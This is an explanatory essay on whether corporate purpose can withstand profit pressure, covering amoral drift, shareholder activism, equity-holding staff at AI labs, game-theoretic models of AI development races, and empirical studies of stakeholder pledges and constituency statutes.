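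The argument also assumes that shareholders want money. If most of them preferred the clean plant, directors who depend on their votes would have a reason to choose it, although stock-based pay would still encourage those directors to favor profit.

### Why shareholders who care may still sell

Hart and Zingales set out to explain how companies could become indifferent to harm even when their shareholders are not. In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. Someone with a weight of 0 ignores it, and someone with a weight of 1 treats it like a loss of her own, in proportion to her holding. When she votes, she considers the case in which her vote decides the matter. She therefore prefers the clean process if

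clean profit > dirty profit − λ × harm.

For the plant, this means 40 > 100 − 200λ, which holds for any weight λ above 0.3. If every shareholder had a weight of 0.5, they would all vote for the clean process.

Now a bidder appears who cares only about money. To keep the sums simple, treat one year's profit as the whole value of the company, so the clean plant is worth $40 million. The bidder offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $70 million. He also announces that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at only $50 million. A shareholder with 0.1% of the company faces these payments:

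| Her choice | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Keep her shares | $40,000 | $50,000 |

Selling pays better in both cases. She would keep her shares if she knew they would settle the outcome, because she would then count half of her $200,000 share of the harm, or $100,000, as a loss. But she is one of perhaps a thousand shareholders. If she puts the chance that her decision settles the outcome at one in a thousand, she counts the harm as a loss of $100, against a gain of at least $20,000. She would keep her shares only if she put that chance above about one in five.

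Every other shareholder reasons the same way, so the bid succeeds. The bidder pays $70 million for a plant that can earn him $100 million, and the neighbours suffer $200 million of harm that all the former shareholders would have voted to prevent. Directors who expect such a bid may adopt the dirty process themselves, since a bidder would gain nothing by buying a company that already earns $100 million. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift.

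The drift toward profit does not reverse. A well-meaning buyer would have to pay $100 million for the dirty plant, which would be worth only $40 million after being cleaned up. In the model, buyers feel responsible for harm they cause but not for harm they merely leave alone, so nothing makes up for the $60 million loss.

Different moral assumptions would change the result. People who followed Kant's rule of acting only as they could want everyone to act would not sell to the bidder, however small their holdings. Hart and Zingales point out that such people would also never free-ride, shirk or overcharge for a used car, so much of economics would no longer apply. People who feel guilty about any harm they could have prevented are easier to imagine. Such a person might buy a dirty company to clean it up, but only if she already owned a large share of it and the harm was very large compared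 with the profit.

Takeover law is a bigger problem for the theory, as Hart and Zingales acknowledge. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. If holdouts would get the same $70 million valuation, and the bidder buys nothing without a majority, shareholders who expect the bid to fail can safely refuse. Poison pills also push bidders towards a shareholder vote, in which shareholders consider what happens if their own vote is decisive. Activist hedge funds, which have largely replaced hostile bidders, need other shareholders' votes too.

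Hart and Zingales think some drift survives because boards and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a duty to maximize market value. They cite Martin Shkreli, the former chief executive of the drug company Turing, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and said that Delaware law required him to maximize shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales are right about everyday decisions like that one, because the business judgment rule would have protected Shkreli if he had kept the price down for the sake of the company's reputation. But the belief is much closer to the truth when an ordinary corporation is up for sale. Under the Revlon rule, directors could not turn down the plant's bidder out of concern for the neighbours.

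Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on broad company policy. In such a vote, the plant would stay clean if the median shareholder's weight exceeded 0.3. To keep out frivolous proposals, they suggest requiring the support of perhaps 5% of the shares. They concede that if shareholders' social views differ enough, maximizing market value might still be the best workable rule.

### When the largest investors pushed

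Most American shareholders would not cast these votes themselves. By 2017, according to Hart and Zingales, institutions held about 60% of publicly traded shares and households only 27%. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they were encouraged that shareholders had become much more active on environmental and social issues, in some cases pressing companies to do things that might reduce their market value.

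Roe (2026), in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed*, discusses the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which together vote about a fifth of the stock in most American public companies. Because their funds own shares across the economy, advocates hoped that they would care about harm that one company does to another. If half of the plant's $200 million of harm fell on other companies in a fund's portfolio, and the fund held the same percentage of each company, the dirty process would lose the fund $100 for every $60 it gained. The fund would then want the clean process even if it had no concern for the neighbours.

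In the late 2010s, BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, wrote to company leaders every year, urging them to serve purposes beyond profit and arguing that society was turning to companies because governments had failed. BlackRock supported more than 45% of environmental and social proposals at shareholder meetings in 2020–21, but 4% in 2023–24.

Several states withdrew money from BlackRock's management or threatened to, Texas lawmakers questioned its executives, and state attorneys general began to threaten legal action. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that asset managers should not be "the environmental police". In early 2026, Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle a suit led by Texas and promised not to press companies to cut carbon emissions.

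Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the campaigners misunderstood why government had failed. If a legislature is too deadlocked to act, private pressure may work instead. But if an industry or the voters blocked a law, they will also resist when investors try to get the same result through companies. For example, the oil industry opposed a carbon tax, and according to one estimate he cites, an average American family would pay no more than a hundredth of the social cost to cut emissions. He also doesn't think changes of president explain the retreat, since BlackRock's activism grew under a hostile administration and shrank under a friendly one.

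This explanation fits BlackRock well, but BlackRock was unusually visible and campaigned on some of the most divisive subjects in American politics. Roe himself suggests that investors seeking modest changes "under the radar" might have done better. Few politicians would have noticed a change at a single chemical plant. The opponents' methods are also vulnerable in court. In February 2026 a federal court struck down a Texas law that penalized financial firms for avoiding fossil fuel companies, and the state appealed.

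The attorneys general had revived Friedman's complaint. They accused BlackRock of using its clients' money for political ends, and BlackRock could not show that the clients had asked for this. A vote among investors in its funds would have given BlackRock a better answer, although it would not have won over the oil industry.

### Staff who own shares

AI companies seemed to have escaped most of these pressures. When the Harvard Law Review published *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic had no scattered public shareholders whom a hostile bidder could win over, and their founders had given the boards unusual protection from investors. *Amoral Drift* argues that "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without, were a greater threat than the investors the founders had guarded against.

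Startups create superstakeholders because they are short of cash. Skilled engineers are scarce and expensive, so startups pay them partly in shares, which can become extremely valuable. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so the shares that staff had kept nearly tripled in value on paper. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, also had a stake in OpenAI's profits.

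Owning shares changes which risks a person wants the company to take. Suppose launching a product early has a 60% chance of tripling a company's value and a 40% chance of destroying it. An engineer who receives only a salary gains little from success and could lose her job, so she would rather wait. A colleague's $2 million in shares would be worth $3.6 million on average after the launch. He also has little fear of unemployment, because rivals would hire him. When OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and he returned within days.

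*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that drift "may still be inevitable". Its premises are plausible: AI startups have to pay employees in shares, employees with shares want profit, and these employees can cripple the company by leaving. This shows that pressure for profit will continue even where investors have no control over the board, but not that the board must give in to it.

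The argument uses Hart and Zingales's term without their mechanism. The plant's shareholders sold because none of them expected their own choice to decide the outcome. If a few indispensable engineers could stop the dirty process by threatening to resign, however, Hart and Zingales's model implies that any with a weight above 0.3 would want to do it. This holds however many shares they own, because the responsibility they feel grows with their stake just as their profit does. The conclusion therefore also requires that staff care little about the harm or do not believe in it. That may well be true of some companies, and in a protest by hundreds of people, each can again feel that one more signature makes no difference. But a company can also hire people who believe in its mission, and they can threaten to leave if it strays from it.

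The shortage of cash may not last either. A company with large revenues can pay its engineers in cash, although it would have trouble taking back the shares they already own.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also discusses possible remedies. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It could also raise money through cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Neither remedy looks strong. Share awards would depend on measuring safety, which is hard, so Tirole's problem returns. One study the paper cites found that executives almost always reach the environmental and social targets in their pay plans. Share awards also typically run for three years, while some dangers from AI might take decades to appear. Few investors may want the debt. These are good reasons to expect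 drift, but they don't make it inevitable.

Fried and Reiter raise a different objection, which concerns two boards that did not choose profit. They count three companies whose self-appointed guardians can override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In their view, the guardians at two of the three harmed or endangered investors and also set back their own missions.

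The claim that boards will inevitably choose profit would be stronger if companies that gave up their mission could never recover it. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of giving up its mission permanently. The chance that it has done so is 65% after ten years and 88% after twenty, and it keeps rising. Hart and Zingales gave a reason to expect the loss to be permanent after a takeover, since buying a dirty company to clean it up loses money. Nobody has given a comparable reason to expect it to be permanent when staff cause it, since staff come and go and the company can buy back their shares.

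## Can one company hold back when its rivals will not?

A board that believes in its company's purpose, has the votes to defend it and keeps its staff may still be unable to act on that purpose if customers and investors can go to a rival that takes fewer precautions. The company then loses business by holding back, and may not prevent the harm, because the rival may cause it instead. AI developers face an acute version of this problem in the AI race, where each developer gains by moving faster and so has a reason to spend less time on safety.

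### When competition erodes ethics

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition explains better. One of his examples is child labour. Suppose a factory that employs only adults can make a shirt for $10, while one that employs children can make it for $8. If shoppers can't tell the shirts apart, the price will move towards $8, and the first factory will lose money until it copies its rival or closes. Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people can better afford to behave well.

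Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole are less pessimistic about the short run. In *The Morality of Markets* (2024), they find that intense competition need not lower the standards of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions and still make a profit. Roughly, this is because such suppliers can cut their prices instead. Suppose the first factory's owner could save $2 a shirt by employing children, but would give up $3 a shirt to avoid it. If a rival undercuts her, she would rather cut her price than employ children. This remains true as competition gets tougher, provided she has some margin left. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that highly ethical suppliers and nonprofits, which may have no such margin, might have to lower their standards.

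This defence of markets probably doesn't apply to a race. Precautions slow a lab down as well as costing it money, and if most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, a lab cannot make up for being late by charging less.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not competed by steadily cutting safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company pay for much of the harm its products cause. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may struggle to as well. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay.

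Askell and her colleagues, all then at OpenAI, also doubt that being first is always valuable. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some industries they do better than the leader. If the same is true of AI, a careful lab gives up much less by waiting.

### A model of the race

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

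A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also makes its own AI more dangerous by *ε*, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. No team has a reason to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which gives

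*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

Let *μ* be how much differences in capability matter to the result, *e* the enmity between teams, and *n* the number of teams. If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the danger rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as *μ* rises, because cutting corners then has less effect on the result.

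Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
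| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut its precautions enough that the second team won't try to beat it by cutting its own further. If the gap between their capabilities is *Δ* and the enmity between teams is *e*, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 50%, while one only 0.1 ahead chooses 10%.

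However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when *μ* and enmity are both low. More teams can also reduce the danger slightly if each knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Later work supports the main result about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

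Armstrong's model represents a company's purpose through *e*, its enmity toward rival teams. If every team had *e* = 0, all of them would choose complete safety. But one such team among careless rivals would still have a reason to win, because its own AI would be safer than theirs. It would then have to calculate how much speed to give up for safety.

### What one lab's restraint can achieve

Suppose lab A's system would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and lab B's a 30% chance, and each lab is equally likely to win the race. The total risk is 25%. A then slows down and uses the time to cut its own risk to 5%. If its chance of winning falls to 40%, the total risk is 40% of 5% plus 60% of 30%, or 20%. If its chance falls to 10%, the total risk is 27.5%, which is higher than before A slowed down. In this example, slowing down lowers the total risk only if A keeps more than a 20% chance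 of winning.

Another way to write the same sum is

total risk = B's risk − A's chance of winning × (B's risk − A's risk).

A therefore reduces the danger by its chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage over B. At the start, A had a 50% chance of winning and a 10-point advantage, so it reduced the danger by 5 points. Slowing down raises the advantage to 25 points, so A reduces the danger by 10 points if it keeps a 40% chance of winning, but by only 2.5 points if it keeps a 10% chance.

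How much of its chance of winning A can give up depends heavily on B's risk. If B's risk were 60%, A would need to keep a 36% chance of winning for the same restraint to help. If B's risk were 21%, a 3% chance would be enough, and if B were safer than A, slowing down could never increase the total risk. A lab that thinks its rivals are reckless therefore has a stronger argument for staying fast. Outsiders should be a little suspicious of that argument, since a lab that wants to go fast for other reasons would also like to think its rivals are reckless.

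Nobody has measured how quickly a delay reduces a lab's chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative figure in which each year of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize by 2.5. On that figure, A would have a 40% chance if it arrived about five months after B, and would reach the 20% threshold at about 18 months, so it would have a fair amount of time to be careful. If almost everything went to the first lab to finish, a delay of a few weeks could be too long.

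The example holds B's behaviour fixed, which is its biggest simplification. B might copy A's precautions, perhaps because customers or staff start to expect them. Even if A's chance of winning fell to 10%, the total risk would be lower than before as long as B cut its risk by about three points. A government might also see from A's conduct that the precautions are practical and decide to require them. If B was hurrying mainly to keep up with A, slowing A down might slow the whole field and leave more time for safety research.

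### How rivals might respond

Models differ on whether rivals would slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and his two colleagues think a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its competitors to slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off, according to an account of their paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. Armstrong's model gives a similar result when capabilities are public, since a leader whose closest rival drops back has room for more precautions.

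In Gan's model, the winning lab gets a prize, and every lab that survives also keeps a business of some value. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with that business, and speed up if it is too small. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's business, and with four, more than eight times.

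Gan also estimates how much one lab's restraint would achieve. His model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs split their computing power between research, safety and customers. When they race, they put half their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same research share, set to maximize their joint profits, the period would stretch to 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

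If only one lab adopted that share, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the probability would fall to 57%. That fall is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Most of the shortfall arises because any lab's system can cause a catastrophe, whereas in the example of A and B only the winner's can. If the two rivals didn't react, the probability would still be about 61%.

Gan notes that these figures come from an imagined scenario. He takes the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose to put half their computing power into research. If the probability of catastrophe under racing were 25% instead, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%, a much smaller gain in percentage points. The comparison between one lab and three is more informative than any single figure. In this model, one lab's restraint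 reduces the danger somewhat but leaves most of it in place.

Some evidence also comes from people playing a simplified race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's previous moves and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that a lab that slows down will find it harder to stay careful as the gap grows, even if its rival has become less anxious. The participants didn't have boards, investors or years to think about their decisions, so the result may not carry over to companies.

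### Why labs might cooperate

If each lab would prefer a safer race but none wants to slow down alone, they face what Askell and her co-authors call a collective action problem. All of them would be better off if they cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and the labs could still compete on everything else.

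Whether a lab should cooperate depends on how likely it thinks the other is to do the same, and on what it would get in each case. Askell and her colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each lab is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain more if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: a lab loses less if it cooperates alone.
- Low advantage: a lab gains less by exploiting the other's cooperation.
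- Shared downside: both do worse if neither cooperates.

Some invented numbers show how these factors work together. Suppose each lab gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 12. Neither lab will cooperate, however much it trusts the other, because it does better by defecting whatever the other does. The changes below take effect one after another, and each stays in place for the next:

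| Change | A lab cooperates if it thinks the chance the other will is |
|---|---|
| None | never high enough |
| Liability cuts the reward for defecting alone from 12 to 8 | above 67% |
| Customers reward a lab that cooperates alone, which now gets 2 | above 50% |
| Both labs expect an accident if neither cooperates, and now value that outcome at 2 | above 0% |

Trust between the labs does not help until something reduces the reward for exploiting it. After that, each improvement in the payoffs reduces the trust they need. A corporate purpose can also change the payoffs if a board counts harm to outsiders as a loss. But a sincere board changes only its own payoffs. It still has to guess what its rival will do, and its rival has to decide whether the purpose is real.

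Cooperation is easier between labs that deal with each other repeatedly, because each can reward good conduct and punish bad. Very rapid progress would weaken this effect, since a lab that fell behind might not get another chance to respond. Cooperation is also harder when labs are nearly level, because the temptation to pull ahead is greatest then. OpenAI addressed that case in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

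### When the danger itself makes labs slow down

A catastrophe would also destroy the labs' own profits, so a large enough danger could make even a selfish lab careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster is a risk only when the leading firm goes beyond what that knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

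Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. If both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so if it creates a constant risk of more than 5% a year, both firms would be better off if neither raced. Each might still be tempted to race ahead, because a firm that advances alone benefits from its own progress without the losses its rival's progress would cause.

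Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is stable when the risk is low and holding back is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Holding back is easier to sustain when safety improves faster and when firms are more patient about profits.

This result is more encouraging than Armstrong's model, but it assumes that both firms agree about how dangerous the technology is. In practice, a board that believes the risk is high may have rivals that believe it is low. Those rivals will behave as if they were in the low-risk case, where racing is stable, even if they are wrong. Evidence that convinced everyone of the danger would then achieve more than one company's purpose.

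Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information, finding that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a time, because it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which covers a similar race, firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop as well. When they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side carries on in the hope that the other will give up first.

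In Armstrong's model, secrecy makes the race safer because teams choose their precautions only once. A team that knows more about its rival can better judge how close the race is, but it cannot respond to what the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so information lets them catch a rival that breaks away. Real labs make these decisions repeatedly, so the newer model seems closer to their position. Information can still make a race safer or more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a developer that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up, while one that learns it is far behind may give up and so reduce the danger.

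### The argument for staying at the frontier

Safety-minded labs often answer calls for restraint by saying they must stay among the leaders to have any influence. The simplest version of this argument is "if we don't build it, they will," which the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes. The arithmetic of A and B gives the labs' argument some support, because A's precautions matter more when A is more likely to win. A leading lab can also study the most capable systems directly, develop safety methods that others can copy, and advise governments from experience.

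Companies with no interest in safety could use the same argument. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that once there are enough competitors, firms will race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A board's decision to stay in the race therefore wouldn't, by itself, show outsiders whether its concern for safety was sincere.

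The main reply is that a safety-minded lab adds another competitor. In Gan's model, two racing labs face a 53% probability of catastrophe and three face 75%. He assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at a given research share, so the increase comes entirely from each lab racing harder. But the third lab in that model is no more careful than the others. A cautious one could have the opposite effect. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that a government project putting safety ahead of speed could make private firms more careful.

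The example of A and B also leaves out what B would have done if A had never existed. Suppose B, without a close rival, would have taken more time and had a 20% risk instead of 30%. In the best result in the example, A cuts its own risk to 5% and keeps a 40% chance of winning, but the total risk is still 20%. A's years of careful work would only have offset the pressure it put on B. If other rivals would have pushed B's risk to 28% anyway, A's presence would have reduced the total risk by 8 percentage points.

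The argument for staying in the race is stronger in a crowded field, because each additional team adds less risk. In Armstrong's simplest case, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, a third team raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%, but a tenth raises it only from 89% to 90%. A lab that helped start the race bears more responsibility than one that joined late.

In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, a lab that follows closely behind the leader makes the leader cut its precautions. The follower could study advanced systems without setting the pace, but its research and advice would have to do enough good to make up for that pressure.

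Staying at the frontier also does nothing for safety if the lab gives up its precautions to stay there. If A matched B's speed by accepting B's 30% risk, the overall risk would be 30% whichever of them won. A board that uses the company's purpose to justify staying in the race should be able to show how much safer its systems are than its rivals', and how much speed it gave up to make them safer.

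## Have companies that promised to serve stakeholders behaved differently?

AI developers are not the first companies to promise to look beyond profit. In 2019, the heads of many of America's largest companies signed a statement making that promise. More than thirty states have passed laws that let directors consider stakeholders' interests, and some companies have gone further and written a purpose into their charters. Researchers know much more about the weaker promises than about the binding ones, partly because far more large companies have made the weaker ones.

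### The Business Roundtable's statement

The Business Roundtable is an association of chief executives of large American companies. From 1997 its official position was that "corporations exist principally to serve shareholders." On 19 August 2019 it published a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, in which 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Mayer welcomed it as a profoundly significant moment, but others thought it was public relations.

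Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, tested these two readings on 128 American public companies that had joined the statement. They collected more than 600 corporate documents and looked for signs, over the following two years, that the companies expected to change anything. The most useful documents were the governance guidelines, which describe what a board is for. In that time, 105 companies updated their guidelines. Only nine changed the wording about purpose, and 57 kept wording that named only shareholders as the people directors serve. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and still described the board's job as looking after shareholders' long-term interests.

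Other documents support the same conclusion. Shareholders of 26 signatories submitted proposals about implementing the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most explicitly said that joining the statement did not require them to treat stakeholders differently. Most signatories' guidelines required directors to own company stock or receive some of their pay in it, but none tied directors' pay to the welfare of any other group. In an earlier survey, Bebchuk and Tallarita had found that chief executives generally signed without asking their boards for the approval they would normally seek for a major decision.

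This is good evidence that the signatories did not think they had taken on a new obligation, but weaker evidence about how they treated people. Almost 70% of the public companies that signed are incorporated in Delaware, so a board that wanted to do more for its workers still had a legal reason to leave the word "shareholders" in its guidelines. A company that already treated its staff well could also have truthfully said it had nothing to change. Because Bebchuk and Tallarita looked only at signatories, their results don't show whether signatories behaved better or worse than other companies.

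*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, giving more weight to those that most resembled the signatories in size, profitability, growth, debt and several other respects. It counted penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal rules, most often on workplace safety, pay or pollution, in 2018 and 2020.

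Signatories were about 21 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation in a given year. The weighting gives the two groups equal importance, so from the size of each gap and the average for the whole sample we can work out roughly what the rates were:

| Companies with at least one violation in a year | Signatories | Comparable companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal violation | 65% | 44% |
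| Labour or workplace safety | 45% | 31% |
| Environment | 25% | 14% |

The gap did not narrow after the companies signed. Their carbon emissions were no lower than their peers' and were higher on some measures, and they spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies. They did not earn higher returns either, so it is hard to argue that they were treating stakeholders badly to benefit shareholders.

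A company with more sites and staff has more chances to break a rule, and its market value may not fully reflect this. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched companies by number of employees, which partly answers this objection. A more serious weakness is that their main test covers only one year after the statement, which was the first year of the pandemic. Another version adds 2021 and reaches the same conclusion, but two years is still a short time for a large company to change its habits. The study therefore seems to offer stronger evidence that signatories weren't already model companies than that signing made no difference in the end.

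Signatories look better on other measures. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) compared their ESG scores with those of other public companies. These scores are commercial ratings of environmental, social and governance performance. In 2019 signatories scored higher for treatment of employees and communities, human rights, resource use and emissions. Their scores for employees and communities then improved further. They were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

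Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ESG scores. They give this little weight because other research suggests that the scores mainly reflect how much a company discloses, not its legal record or carbon emissions. So the disagreement between the two studies is mostly about which measure to trust. For the harms that regulators police, a record of penalties looks more reliable than a score that rewards disclosure. But a record of penalties can't show whether a company pays well above the legal minimum, or whether it left Russia when it was free to stay. A promise to stakeholders ought to cover such conduct too.

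Dammann and Lawrence think the statement carried information because breaking it would be embarrassing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chief executive gains 10 units of goodwill by signing and loses 50 if exposed as a hypocrite. A sincere signatory has a 10% chance of being exposed, because even sincere people sometimes fall short, and an insincere one has a 40% chance. The sincere executive expects to lose 5 units, less than the 10 gained, and signs. The insincere one expects to lose 20 and doesn't, so investors can treat a signature as evidence of sincerity. If exposure took away only 20 units, the expected losses would fall to 2 and 8, both executives would sign, and investors would learn nothing from a signature.

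Rajgopal doubts that anyone punishes companies for hypocrisy. In an article from Columbia Business School, he asks why anyone should bother with commitments if nobody can hold companies to them. He thinks customers are the best hope until there is some way to enforce the commitments, and he cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour. But customers can only act on what they know, and few look up a company's workplace safety record.

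The statement may not have promised much, even if every signatory was sincere. Dammann and Lawrence agree with the critics that it did not reject shareholder primacy. They read it as claiming that protecting stakeholders is essential to shareholders' long-term wealth, and that managers have a moral duty to stakeholders, which can guide them when two options look equally profitable. A company could honour both claims without ever giving up any expected profit.

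### What directors did when the law let them protect stakeholders

Directors sometimes say they would do more for stakeholders if the law allowed it. Constituency statutes give them that permission, so the conduct of boards covered by these statutes can be used to test the claim. Legal scholars have criticized Twitter's board for dropping its commitments to stakeholders in the sale to Musk but, according to JD Supra, they do not claim that it broke the law. A board covered by a constituency statute could less easily blame the Revlon rule, which requires directors to seek the best price for shareholders when they sell control of a company.

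Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. All the companies were incorporated in one of 17 states with a constituency statute in force. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, to run them for a high return and then sell them. Bebchuk and his colleagues chose these sales because they often put employees and other stakeholders at risk, so a board that cared about those groups had good reason to ask for protections for them.

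The boards were able to bargain. Talks with the buyer lasted a median of 172.5 days, and in 78% of the sales the company got the buyer to improve its terms. Shareholders received a median premium of 25% over the earlier share price. A company's executives together received a median of $13 million for their shares and a median of $8 million in extra payments, such as severance. In a third of the sales, the buyer committed in advance to keep the chief executive or other top managers.

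Stakeholders generally got nothing. A small minority of the agreements contained some protection for them, but Bebchuk and his colleagues judged these terms "generally cosmetic". Executives had large sums at stake. In the sale of the food company Heinz, worth $30 billion in 2020 dollars, they received about $214 million for their shares and $179 million in other payments, and the buyer committed to keep nine of them.

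These findings call for some caution because employees and suppliers may already have contracts that protect them when a company changes hands, so the board may not need to ask for anything. In a version of the article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Bebchuk and his colleagues accept this but reply that legislators passed the statutes because they thought such contracts did not protect people enough. The sample also includes only sales that boards agreed to, so it leaves out any case in which a board used its freedom to turn away a harmful buyer. Such a refusal might have helped stakeholders more than any clause in an agreement.

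The study has no comparison group of companies in states without a statute, but this matters less than usual because protections were so rare under the statutes that they could hardly have been much rarer elsewhere. Bebchuk and his colleagues also considered whether directors were unsure what the statutes allowed, expected courts to apply the Revlon rule anyway, or followed the norms of their profession. They concluded that the directors' own incentives were the most plausible explanation. This fits the numbers well, but incentives and professional norms would be hard to tell apart because both would lead a board to concentrate on the price.

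Other research on the same statutes is much more favourable. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) compared companies incorporated in states that adopted a statute with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. Suppose the typical company's patents rose from 10 to 13 a year in adopting states and from 10 to 11 elsewhere. They would attribute the two extra patents to the statute, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

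Flammer and Kacperczyk found that companies covered by the statutes produced more patents, and that later patents cited theirs more often. According to MIT News, citations per patent rose by at least 6.3%. Kacperczyk's explanation is that people became more willing to take risks, which matters because pursuing breakthrough ideas takes time and can endanger a career. *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance* used the same method and found a 1.7% rise in sales growth, with a larger effect at companies that rely heavily on labour.

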